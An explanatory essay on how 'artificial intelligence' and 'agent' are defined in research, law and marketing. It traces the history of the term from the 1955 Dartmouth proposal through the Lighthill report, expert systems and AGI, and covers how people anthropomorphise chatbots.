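# What "artificial intelligence" means in research and in marketing, and how the difference affects public beliefs

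## What "artificial intelligence", "agent" and "anthropomorphism" mean

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is the name of a research field, begun in the 1950s, in which researchers try to make machines do things that take intelligence in people. Companies also use it as a label for products. Other AI terms are used in both research and marketing. "Agent", for example, was a technical term in computer science long before software firms began selling "agents". The two uses overlap enough that a reader can switch between them without noticing, and what people believe about a machine may depend partly on which use they had in mind.

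A shop might tell a customer, "Our AI agent understood your request and decided to issue a refund." An engineer may take this to mean that a program turned the customer's message into an instruction containing an order number and an amount, and that the shop's ordinary payment system carried it out because the amount was below a limit a manager had set. On this reading, "understood" means that the program identified the right kind of request, and "decided" means that no employee approved the refund. The customer may wrongly conclude that the program grasped why he was annoyed, weighed his case and chose to be generous. Or he may dismiss it as a canned script with a fancy name, and never bring it a complicated complaint that it could have resolved.

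### Three uses of "AI"

People use "AI" to refer to a research field, to a family of techniques that came out of it, and to make a claim about a product. The techniques include machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, and older methods in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules written by experts. Sellers decide what "AI" means when they apply it to a product, so a buyer cannot tell from the label which of these techniques the product uses, if any. A firm may use the label for a product that only follows a short list of fixed rules, and a mail provider may filter spam with machine learning without ever mentioning AI.

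Researchers have never settled on one definition of the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote its best-known textbook, sort the proposed definitions by the builders' goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* presents their scheme as a grid with two choices: whether the machine should match people or an ideal of rationality, and whether it should do so in its reasoning or its behaviour.

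The most demanding definition in the grid is thinking like a person. The philosopher John Haugeland's phrase "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" fits this definition. A program that reaches good answers in a way no human mind does would not qualify, and nobody can judge that a program qualifies without some theory of how humans think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most popular stories explore this kind of AI, so it is probably close to what the refunded customer imagines.

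Alan Turing's imitation game sets no requirement for what goes on inside the machine. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. A sufficiently good chatbot would count as acting like a person, but a program that plans delivery routes would not, however well it planned them. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with this game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that he did not establish that a machine that passes must be thinking.

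Definitions by rational thought, such as Patrick Winston's, take in programs that reason correctly, a theorem prover for example, and leave out a machine that reacts well without reasoning at all. Russell and Norvig prefer rational action, which takes in both. For them the field is the study of agents, meaning only systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on it. Russell writes the standard down exactly. Let *f* be the rule by which an agent turns what it senses into actions, *E* the class of environments it may face, and *U* a measure that scores what happens there. If *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) is the score the rule can expect, the perfectly rational agent is

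*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*),

that is, the rule with the highest expected score. Usually nobody can build it. An unbeatable chess algorithm is easy to specify and would take far too long to run, so Russell settles for the best program that a given machine can execute. This definition is generous about methods and has no place for a faithful model of human thought whose human errors lose points. Understanding and feeling do not appear in the formula, and the designer has to choose *U*.

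### Legal definitions

Lawmakers need a definition that settles which products a rule covers. In 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, revised its definition of AI. It now covers any machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers" from its input how to produce an output, for example a forecast, a piece of text, a recommendation or a decision, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Under this definition, AI systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after release.

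Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, uses almost the same words but makes autonomy part of the definition itself, requiring that the system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This requirement is easy to meet. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a program as autonomous enough if a person types something in and the program produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptation after release is optional. The definition excludes programs mainly through the word "infers", which the Commission ties to machine learning and to methods that reason from encoded knowledge.

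So the definition covers spam filters, language models and early expert systems for medical diagnosis. It leaves out ordinary spreadsheets, a dashboard of sales figures, and a forecast that gives tomorrow's temperature as last week's average. The Commission also lists among systems outside the definition a chess program that searches through moves with the minimax algorithm (choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad) and scores positions by rules of thumb. Yet such programs are standard examples of AI, and the same guidelines elsewhere list search among AI techniques. The Commission also excludes some systems that use machine learning, such as one that helps a satellite allocate bandwidth, and suggests that many years of established use can indicate that software is only "basic data processing". Researchers can therefore consider a product AI even when it falls outside the Act.

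The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Most systems that meet the definition face no obligations under the Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to simplify how its rules take effect.

The guidelines give "decided" a fairly clear meaning. The program's output is a recommendation if an employee reviews the proposed refund, and a decision if the refund goes through automatically. The shop's sentence is accurate in this sense if nobody stepped in, whether or not the program deliberated.

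### What a language model and a chatbot do

The program in the refund example is probably a large language model (LLM), the core of today's chatbots. An LLM produces text in reply to text. Its developer gathers an enormous amount of writing and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. Nobody has to label the examples, because the passage already contains the correct next token. In use, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good replies and ratings of replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing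 it.

A chatbot is a product built around such a model. Each time the user writes something, the software gives the model the conversation so far, usually with hidden instructions from the company, and displays the model's output. The refund "agent" also needs ordinary code that detects when the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as one for a refund of 30 euros on a certain order. The code carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

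A language model produces its output one token at a time, but people often infer too much from this. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. Such findings are evidence against the view that a model only strings together common phrases, though Freire and colleagues do not think they settle whether a model understands anything.

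Even if "artificial intelligence" is only a label, the products that carry it can work well. In late 2026 the best AI products often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still make mistakes that a careful employee would not.

### Capability, autonomy, agency and sentience

People arguing about such products often confuse four properties. Two of these are capability, which is what a system can do, and autonomy, which is how much it does without a person deciding or approving each step. Capability and autonomy vary separately. A program that drafts excellent legal letters for a lawyer to check has a lot of capability and little autonomy, while a spam filter that deletes messages unattended has little capability and a lot of autonomy. The refund program has a fair amount of both, which anyone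 with access to its records can verify.

In the everyday sense, agency means having your own intentions and being answerable for what you do. If the program sends the money to the wrong account, the customer will complain to the shop, and hardly anyone would blame the program as they might blame a careless clerk. It is harder to say whether the program had an intention. Among the philosophers whom Freire and colleagues review, Montemayor denies that language models have communicative intentions, because they lack goals and cannot take part in a joint activity. He was writing about GPT-3, a much earlier model. Attah replies that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense, because they select among many possible things to say. The answer depends largely on how little is enough to count as an intention. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence of agency in the fuller sense,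 and they propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals set by people.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. A chatbot can produce fitting words, such as "I completely understand" in reply to a grieving user, but whether it experiences anything is disputed. The answer depends on what consciousness requires. If the right organisation of information processing is enough, a computer could in principle be conscious. David Chalmers takes that possibility seriously, but has argued that language models so far lack several features that consciousness probably requires, such as unified agency. If consciousness depends on the biology of living bodies, as John Searle held, running the right program would not produce it.

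Experts have mostly leaned towards the view that AI systems are not yet conscious, though few of those surveyed seem to think the idea absurd. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Freire and colleagues cite, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious and 82% rejected or leaned against it, though that was before today's chatbots. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, a 25% chance that they would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100.

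Psychologists who study how people perceive minds use "agency" somewhat differently, for a group of capacities that includes planning, self-control and communication. They contrast it with "experience", which includes feeling and consciousness. A person can believe a machine has a lot of one and none of the other.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) complain that robotics researchers often also use the word for the human features of the machine. Phillips and de Visser reserve "humanlikeness" for what the designer puts in. Two people can attribute different traits to the same design. In the paper's example, a robot with eyes backs away when someone approaches, and one onlooker may conclude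 that it is frightened while another concludes that it is being polite.

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the standard account of when people anthropomorphise, a theory with three factors. The first is knowledge. People know more about humans than about other agents, and they apply that knowledge when something brings it to mind. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples. The second factor is the wish to explain and predict what a thing will do, called effectance motivation. The third is the desire for company, so people who lack social connection should anthropomorphise more. On this theory, customers should respond strongly to the refund program's fluent first-person prose, more so if they badly need to know what it will do next, and more again if they are lonely. Two people could therefore use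 the same chatbot and form different beliefs about it. The theory predates these products, so experiments are needed to show how well it fits them.

Chatbots produce many of these triggers. For *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 replies from a public archive of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, along with answers to 100 prompts they designed to draw out human-like wording. They sorted the human-like wording they found into 17 kinds. Some examples are clear, such as "I think" and "I apologize for the confusion". Others are a stretch. The coders, who call their own interpretation generous, classified "The best language to learn for your career depends" as simulated inner experience. The researchers also chose half the archive replies because they contained words like "I" and "you", so the study is useful for showing the range of such wording,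 but not how common it is.

Phillips and de Visser suggest that exposure to robots, and some understanding of how they work, may limit anthropomorphism over time. But Freire and colleagues cite research in which people who were more familiar with language models and used them more often were more willing to attribute some consciousness to them. This is a correlation, and people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may use it more.

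Talking about what a machine "wants" can be a useful way to predict what it will do. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three stances that someone playing against a chess computer could take to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the electrical inputs through the circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long, and the stance is mainly useful for explaining breakdowns, such as when the computer is unplugged. From the design stance, the player works out what the program will do, assuming that every part functions as it should. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. The player's best hope is the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer has certain information and the goal of winning, and predicting that it will make the most rational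 move. This prediction fails where the program is poorly designed, but it succeeds often enough to be worth making.

People choose among the stances for practical reasons, and the same person can switch between them without contradiction. In Dennett's example, the computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone rewriting the program takes the design stance and the repairman takes the physical stance. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has beliefs. He also doubts that cautious wording changes much, since a player who speaks of the program's "information" and "goal-specifications" instead of its beliefs and desires will reason the same way and make the same predictions.

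The intentional stance doesn't support conclusions about consciousness or moral responsibility because, as Dennett says, it works whatever the answers to those questions are. A customer who thinks a refund program "wants my order number" will probably guess correctly what it will ask for. He can't tell from this whether the program is sorry for the delay, and the shop, not the program, still owes him the money.

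## How researchers have used the term "artificial intelligence" since 1955

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" is in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a grant application dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could spend two months of the next summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. Their co-authors were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

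### The Dartmouth proposal

The project rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so exactly that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and colleagues gave no argument for this, and they did not claim that such a machine would experience anything. They listed seven problems to work on. Two were about computing in general: how to write programs that use a computer's full power, and how to measure the difficulty of a calculation. Four were closer to what most people would call thinking: using language, forming abstractions, improving oneself and being creative. The remaining problem was how networks of idealised nerve cells, or "neuron nets", could form concepts. These nets are distant ancestors of the networks inside today's chatbots.

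*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) acknowledges that nobody had formulated its idea about language very precisely or worked out an example. It suggests that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some well-guided randomness, but calls this idea "clearly incomplete". It still predicts that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of its problems in a single summer. McCarthy admitted in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) that this prediction was far too optimistic.

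The proposal doesn't define intelligence. McCarthy gave a working definition only after the workshop, in a mailing list of interested people, where he described the problem as getting machines to do things that people would call intelligent in a human being. Some copies of the proposal have this list attached, and later writers often quote the definition as if it came from the proposal itself. Minsky's better-known version, in his 1968 book *Semantic Information Processing*, similarly defines AI as the science of making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by men". Both definitions are about what a machine does, so a machine could qualify without having a mind. They are also too broad, because they would include a pocket calculator, which few people would call AI, on the grounds that long division takes intelligence in a child.

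### Was the name marketing from the start?

Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, writes in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the phrase was "a marketing term" even in its first use. On her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems and appeal to a funder. She says they also wanted to distance themselves from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener had founded.

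The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop covered a mix of problems. In the personal statements attached to it, Shannon planned to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and Rochester how to get originality out of a machine. Minsky wanted a machine that would try out solutions on an internal model of its surroundings before acting. McCarthy hoped to design an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself. He told the Computer History Museum that he had previously had no phrase for his interest, but that for the workshop "I had to call it something". The mix of problems doesn't show that "artificial intelligence" was only a marketing term, because researchers could share a goal while using different methods, as surgeons and geneticists do in cancer research.

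There is less evidence that McCarthy chose the name to please the funder. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had already funded some of Wiener's work in the 1940s, so someone who only wanted its money might have kept the familiar name, "cybernetics". Robert Morison, who handled the application, offered $7,500 for five weeks. In his letter he called the subject "this new field of mathematical models for thought", said people at the foundation found it difficult to grasp, and described the grant as "a modest gamble". A duller title might have received no money, but this one did not overcome the foundation's caution.

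In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays on the field by philosophers and social scientists, McCarthy confirmed that "one of the reasons" he invented the term was to get away from cybernetics. He thought the cyberneticians were misguided to concentrate on analog feedback, which an engine governor uses when it continuously senses and corrects the engine's speed. He also did not want to accept Wiener "as a guru" or have to argue with him. Two leading figures in cybernetics, Ross Ashby and Warren McCulloch, still came to the Dartmouth project, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on her husband's notes.

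McCarthy's other reason for choosing the term was impatience with modest names. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume published in 1956 as *Automata Studies*. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled that Shannon was afraid of seeming arrogant and ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and when he named the workshop he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Grace Solomonoff writes that he chose the name partly for its neutrality. The two accounts are compatible, since the phrase states the goal openly without favoring a method.

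These memories were recorded decades later and are not fully reliable. In 1987 McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000. He also said that Jerome Wiesner responded enthusiastically when McCarthy and Minsky asked him for an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958 partly because of the workshop and its name. In the 2007 interview he gave a more ordinary explanation: Wiesner had already promised to support six graduate students and did not know what to do with them.

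Bender is right that the name was promotional. McCarthy used it to announce an ambition to colleagues and backers, and to distance his work from a rival school. But the proposal is good evidence that the name also had a research aim behind it. It was not yet a product label. The four men had nothing to sell, and by McCarthy's account IBM, the company best placed to sell such a product, only tolerated the subject at first and was hostile to it from 1959 until about 1983.

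### Rival names

Several people at Dartmouth did not adopt McCarthy's phrase. Ray Solomonoff wrote "T.M." in his notes, for "thinking machine". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing". Their program, which proved theorems in logic, was one of only two projects there with results from a running computer. Newell (1983) recalled in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that some researchers also briefly used the term "heuristic programming". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often helps but is not guaranteed to work. The name was partly meant to match linear programming and dynamic programming, which were then new mathematical techniques.

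In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) disclaimed responsibility for the term "artificial intelligence", but he saw problems with his own group's phrases too. One was "simulation of cognitive processes". He found in the dictionary that "simulate" can mean "counterfeit", which might suggest that the programs only faked thinking. Simon concluded that, for "artificial intelligence", "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it". He expected people to eventually get so used to the term that it would stop attracting "cheap rhetoric", but people still argue about it even though it has become familiar.

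Simon and Newell made some of the field's boldest claims while they were using the drier name. They wrote in 1958 that the world now had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books was still criticizing them for it in 1983. Stephen Graubard, the editor of the journal *Daedalus*, suggested in his preface to its 1988 issue on artificial intelligence that early researchers might have exaggerated less, and given their critics less to attack, if McCarthy had chosen another name. He also believed that the name had helped them to form a community. Both suggestions are plausible, but he didn't compare AI with any other field, and Simon and Newell's exaggerations under a different name count against the first.

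The people who did use the name also had to decide what belonged under it. Newell describes how, between about 1955 and 1965, AI researchers separated from those who studied learning and pattern recognition, such as recognizing printed letters or speech. Those researchers mostly worked with continuously varying quantities and were inspired by nerve cells, while the AI group wrote programs that manipulated symbols and drew on psychology. In 1971 the field's main international conference decided to stop accepting papers that were purely about pattern recognition, even though neuron nets had been on the Dartmouth list.

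In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what the simplest neural networks can do. Many readers thought it had discredited neural networks altogether, but Papert wrote in *Daedalus* that the book had shown much less than that. He also admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, partly because he and Minsky thought that network projects were wasting funds.

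### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main funder of science in British universities, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who was new to AI, to help it decide which AI projects to support. His 1973 report divided the work called "artificial intelligence" into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning practical applications, which he approved of in principle. Category C was the study of the central nervous system, including computer models of it, which he also considered a respectable subject. The B in category B stood for both "building robots" and "bridge", because this work was supposed to connect the other two. By a robot Lighthill meant a program or device that was neither useful in itself nor part of the study of the nervous system. He thought such work worthwhile only if it contributed to A or C, and he judged that it had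 not.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, answered that Lighthill had left out the main subject of AI research, which is how to represent information and solve problems. This subject is not tied to any one application, or to whether the solver is an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". McCarthy also used chess to show what researchers had learned from this work. The first writers of chess programs assumed, as Lighthill still did, that a program's skill depended on how it scored positions, but experiments showed that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered more. This finding is about problem solving and does not fit well into either automation or brain science.

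McCarthy was less convincing about AI's results. Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary engineers had done better than AI researchers at landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that the engineers' systems depended on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would require AI. That problem was harder, but AI researchers had not solved it.

McCarthy then listed faults of his own. Much AI work had what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone got a computer to do a new thing and published the fact without coherently explaining how the program worked. (Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about a related habit, naming a piece of code after the ability its author hopes it has.) Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had made predictions that failed. He added that the field had no comprehensive review, most likely because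 researchers were confused about its approaches and achievements. Although McCarthy had shown that AI could be a subject in its own right, his admission that researchers could not yet describe it well supports part of Lighthill's case.

British funders cut their support after the report. American agencies had already cut theirs after a critical 1966 report on machine translation. People in the field call such periods of reduced funding "AI winters".

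### Expert systems and the years of avoidance

*Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes how researchers in the 1970s moved from a "power" strategy, which relies on faster computers and more general reasoning methods, to programs with a lot of explicit knowledge about one domain. DENDRAL, an early program of this kind, helped chemists work out the structure of molecules. This approach led to the expert systems of the 1980s, which firms could sell.

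By the mid-1980s, "AI" had become a selling point. According to *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the field, people at the American AI association's 1984 convention kept repeating that artificial intelligence had "finally come of age". A review in *The New York Review of Books* quotes a book jacket that promised machines able to "reason, draw conclusions, make judgments", and even understand speech. Some researchers were unhappy with the commercial success, including Ray Solomonoff, who complained in 1985 that it had lured many bright graduate students from general theory into industrial applications. By 1988, Graubard reported, there was substantial agreement that expert systems were a technological breakthrough, but none about whether they had contributed much to science.

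The market for expert systems shrank at the end of the decade, and the term "artificial intelligence" lost credibility. The journalist John Markoff wrote in *The New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided it for fear of being taken for dreamers. They could describe their work as "machine learning" or "knowledge-based systems" instead. Bender similarly observes that research on particular tasks continues during AI winters, often without the AI label.

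Still, "machine learning" was more than a euphemism. Arthur Samuel, who brought his checkers program to Dartmouth, used the phrase in the title of a 1959 paper. The International Conference on Machine Learning dates from 1980, before the expert-systems boom peaked. Researchers who studied learning had been gradually moving away from AI since the 1950s because of differences in method, and Grace Solomonoff adds that the popularity of rule-based expert systems made probability unfashionable within AI for a time. Somebody who wrote "machine learning" on a grant application in 1995 may have been avoiding an embarrassing term or just describing the work accurately, and we can't determine which from the application alone.

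### The return of "AI" after 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, and won by a wide margin. Similar networks greatly improved speech recognition and translation. Journalists and companies called these systems AI, and researchers began using the term again. Facebook opened a laboratory called Facebook AI Research in 2013, and Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018.

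The organisers of the 1971 conference would have classed much of this work as pattern recognition and sent it elsewhere. Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made a similar point in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. Wiener's programme had close ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, while McCarthy's emphasised logic. Jordan observed that Wiener's programme has come to dominate, but under the name "artificial intelligence", which McCarthy had given to his own.

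Jordan's point about the irony is fair, with some qualifications. McCarthy objected to the focus of cybernetics on analog feedback. He thought intelligence would come from programs on digital computers, and today's networks are such programs. But the name has stayed the same while the techniques have changed, which affects how we should read old judgments of the field. In 1973, Lighthill was judging programs whose rules programmers had written by hand. Both his disappointment and the enthusiasm of 1984 are poor evidence about systems that learn from examples.

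Bender goes further and argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate or match faces. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that the shared name leads buyers to imagine one flexible technology that does them all. She is right that sellers can benefit from this impression. A hospital manager impressed by a chatbot may trust an "AI" tool for predicting which patients will miss appointments, although the chatbot's performance is no evidence that the tool works. But her description fits the technology less well than it used to, because a single language model can now translate, write software and work on research mathematics.

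### The AI effect

People have also stopped using the label for some things they once called AI. Researchers call this the "AI effect". Once a machine can do a task, doing it no longer seems to count as intelligent. Newell noticed a similar pattern among the field's critics, who denied machines whichever mental ability seemed most puzzling at the time. In the 1940s that was purpose, and in the 1950s it was intelligence. In the 1960s, after programs had begun to solve problems, some critics said that machines could never really learn.

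Ashby had suggested a psychological reason in his talk at Dartmouth. According to notes by another participant, Trenchard More, Ashby said that a simple machine seems remarkable when part of its mechanism is hidden. If so, people who learn how a program works may stop being impressed by it, even though it still does the same thing.

Part of the effect depends on which field gets the credit. The first proposals for time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, came partly from AI researchers who wanted to work with their programs interactively. Time-sharing is now a standard part of computing, and McCarthy conceded that there was nothing specifically AI-like about it. Newell recalls that people thought of machine translation as work on machine intelligence before it became part of computational linguistics.

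People sometimes have good reason to change their minds about how much understanding a task requires. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy predicted that a program would need to recognise the patterns behind "chess ideas" to play at master level, and would probably also have to break positions into separate problems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching huge numbers of positions. One could sensibly conclude that chess requires less understanding than McCarthy had thought. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Deep Blue was bad at chess or that the next task will also turn out to be easy, and if people stop counting problems as AI once they are solved, AI will always seem to have achieved nothing.

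### Why researchers coined "artificial general intelligence"

By the 1990s most work called "AI" was on specialised programs, and people who still cared about the original goal wanted a separate term for it. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. The term caught on only after Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel in about 2002 as the title for a collection of essays. The collection appeared in 2007. They wanted to distinguish AGI from "narrow" AI, meaning programs for one kind of task.

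The disagreement behind the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) already existed at the Dartmouth workshop. Ray Solomonoff thought most of the other participants were going too deeply into single problems. He wanted to work lightly on many problems that people can solve, to find out what those problems have in common. The conjecture in the workshop's proposal also covered every feature of intelligence, so AGI is largely a new name for the old aim.

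Bender distinguishes several meanings of "general". Researchers say that a system generalises if it does well on examples that its developers did not use in building it. They also call a learning method general if they can train it for many different tasks. AGI enthusiasts use "general" to mean able to learn as flexibly as a person. An image classifier that does well on new photographs is general in the first sense, but it cannot learn to play chess. Bender complains that researchers have treated very large datasets, or tests with a variety of subtasks, as adequate proxies for generality.

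She also reports Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the pursuit of AGI belongs to a family of ideologies rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. If they are right, that is a reason to examine closely why some advocates want AGI, but the history of the idea does not determine whether anyone can build it.

### Researchers' words and public belief

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who worked on AI, funded it or wrote about it. Their proposals, letters and reviews are good evidence of when, and sometimes why, researchers took up or dropped a word, but much weaker evidence of what other people understood by it. The 1980s book jacket shows what a publisher hoped would sell, but we don't know how many buyers believed what it said.

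Bender argues that when technologists talk earnestly about artificial intelligence, their audiences think of science fiction, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", and Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. This is plausible, since many people had met thinking machines in fiction long before they used one. But the stories show only what people could have read or watched. To learn whether the name "artificial intelligence" makes people expect a mind inside a real product, researchers have to ask them directly, or give them the same machine under different names and compare their answers.

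## How "agent" went from a technical term to a product name

In English, an agent can be anything that acts, or a person who acts for someone else with permission, as a travel agent does. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected the definitions software researchers were using and traced them to one or both of these meanings. The broadest technical definitions cover anything that acts, including a thermostat, while companies that sell agents usually mean something that acts for the customer.

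### Technical definitions

For Russell and Norvig, an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as motors or a screen. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* calls each input a percept, and describes an agent's behaviour as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, writes the function as

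*f* : *P*<sup>∗</sup> → *A*,

where *P* is the set of possible percepts, *P*<sup>∗</sup> is the set of all finite sequences of them, and *A* is the set of actions.

Roli's slides list thermostats among the agents. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the percepts are temperature readings and the actions are heating on and heating off. To avoid constant switching, it turns the heating on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Then *f*(18, 20) = on, because the room is still warming up, but *f*(22, 20) = off, because it is cooling down. The latest reading is 20 in both cases, so the action depends on earlier readings too. The thermostat only has to store whether the heating is on, not an infinite table of all possible histories. Russell and Norvig call the mechanism that produces the behaviour the agent program, to distinguish it from the function.

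Russell and Norvig know their definition of an agent covers nearly everything. One could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", they write, but this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", so on their view there is little point in asking whether a product is really an agent. They also say an agent lacks "autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it perceives. A thermostat that has run untouched for ten years has no autonomy in this sense, though it has plenty if the word means running without a person's approval.

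In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the agent behaves according to a policy, which maps the state it perceives to an action, or to a probability for each action. The state has to include whatever matters from the past, so the thermostat's state would be the temperature and whether the heating is on. At each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward over the long run. A designer could penalise a heating system for every minute the house is cold and every unit of gas it burns, and the system might learn to start an hour before the family wakes. It has a goal only in the sense that somebody chose a number for it to increase. An agent can also be a small part of a machine, such as a component that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's main controller.

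By the mid-1990s "agent" was in fashion. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000, and they worried that the word would become a "noise" term. They distinguished a strong notion of an agent from a weak one, in which an agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or people, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A thermostat isn't an agent even in the weak sense because, although it runs by itself and responds to changes, it doesn't communicate in any language or take the initiative.

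Under the strong notion, designers also describe or build the system in terms of mental states, such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings defend this on the same grounds as Dennett's intentional stance, that such descriptions are sometimes the simplest way to predict what a complicated system will do. They also cite Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, for which such a description is useless. We can consistently describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but anyone who knows how a switch works has a simpler explanation. Whether something is an agent in the strong sense depends partly on how well the observer understands it.

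Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary programs. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues "its own agenda", and affects what it will sense later. Goals set by a designer count as the agent's own agenda. A thermostat qualifies because the heat it turns on changes its next reading. The definition excludes a payroll program, because its output normally has no effect on its later input and it runs once, then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on command is excluded for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and makes corrections as she goes might qualify.

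### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

Researchers also disagreed about whether people should want software that acts for them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates held that year between Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Pattie Maes, who ran a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents. Shneiderman favoured "direct manipulation", his term for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result at once and can undo it.

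Shneiderman showed a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, plotted by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on treatment. Odd lines of points turned out to be youths brought in on the same day, in the same county, on the same drug charge. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a display. His best argument was that people can take responsibility for a decision only if they understand and control what the software does. At one of the debates, for example, a colleague spoiled nearly all the photographs taken with Shneiderman's autofocus camera because the colleague didn't know that it focused on a small area in the centre. Shneiderman thought he, the colleague and the manufacturer might each be partly to blame.

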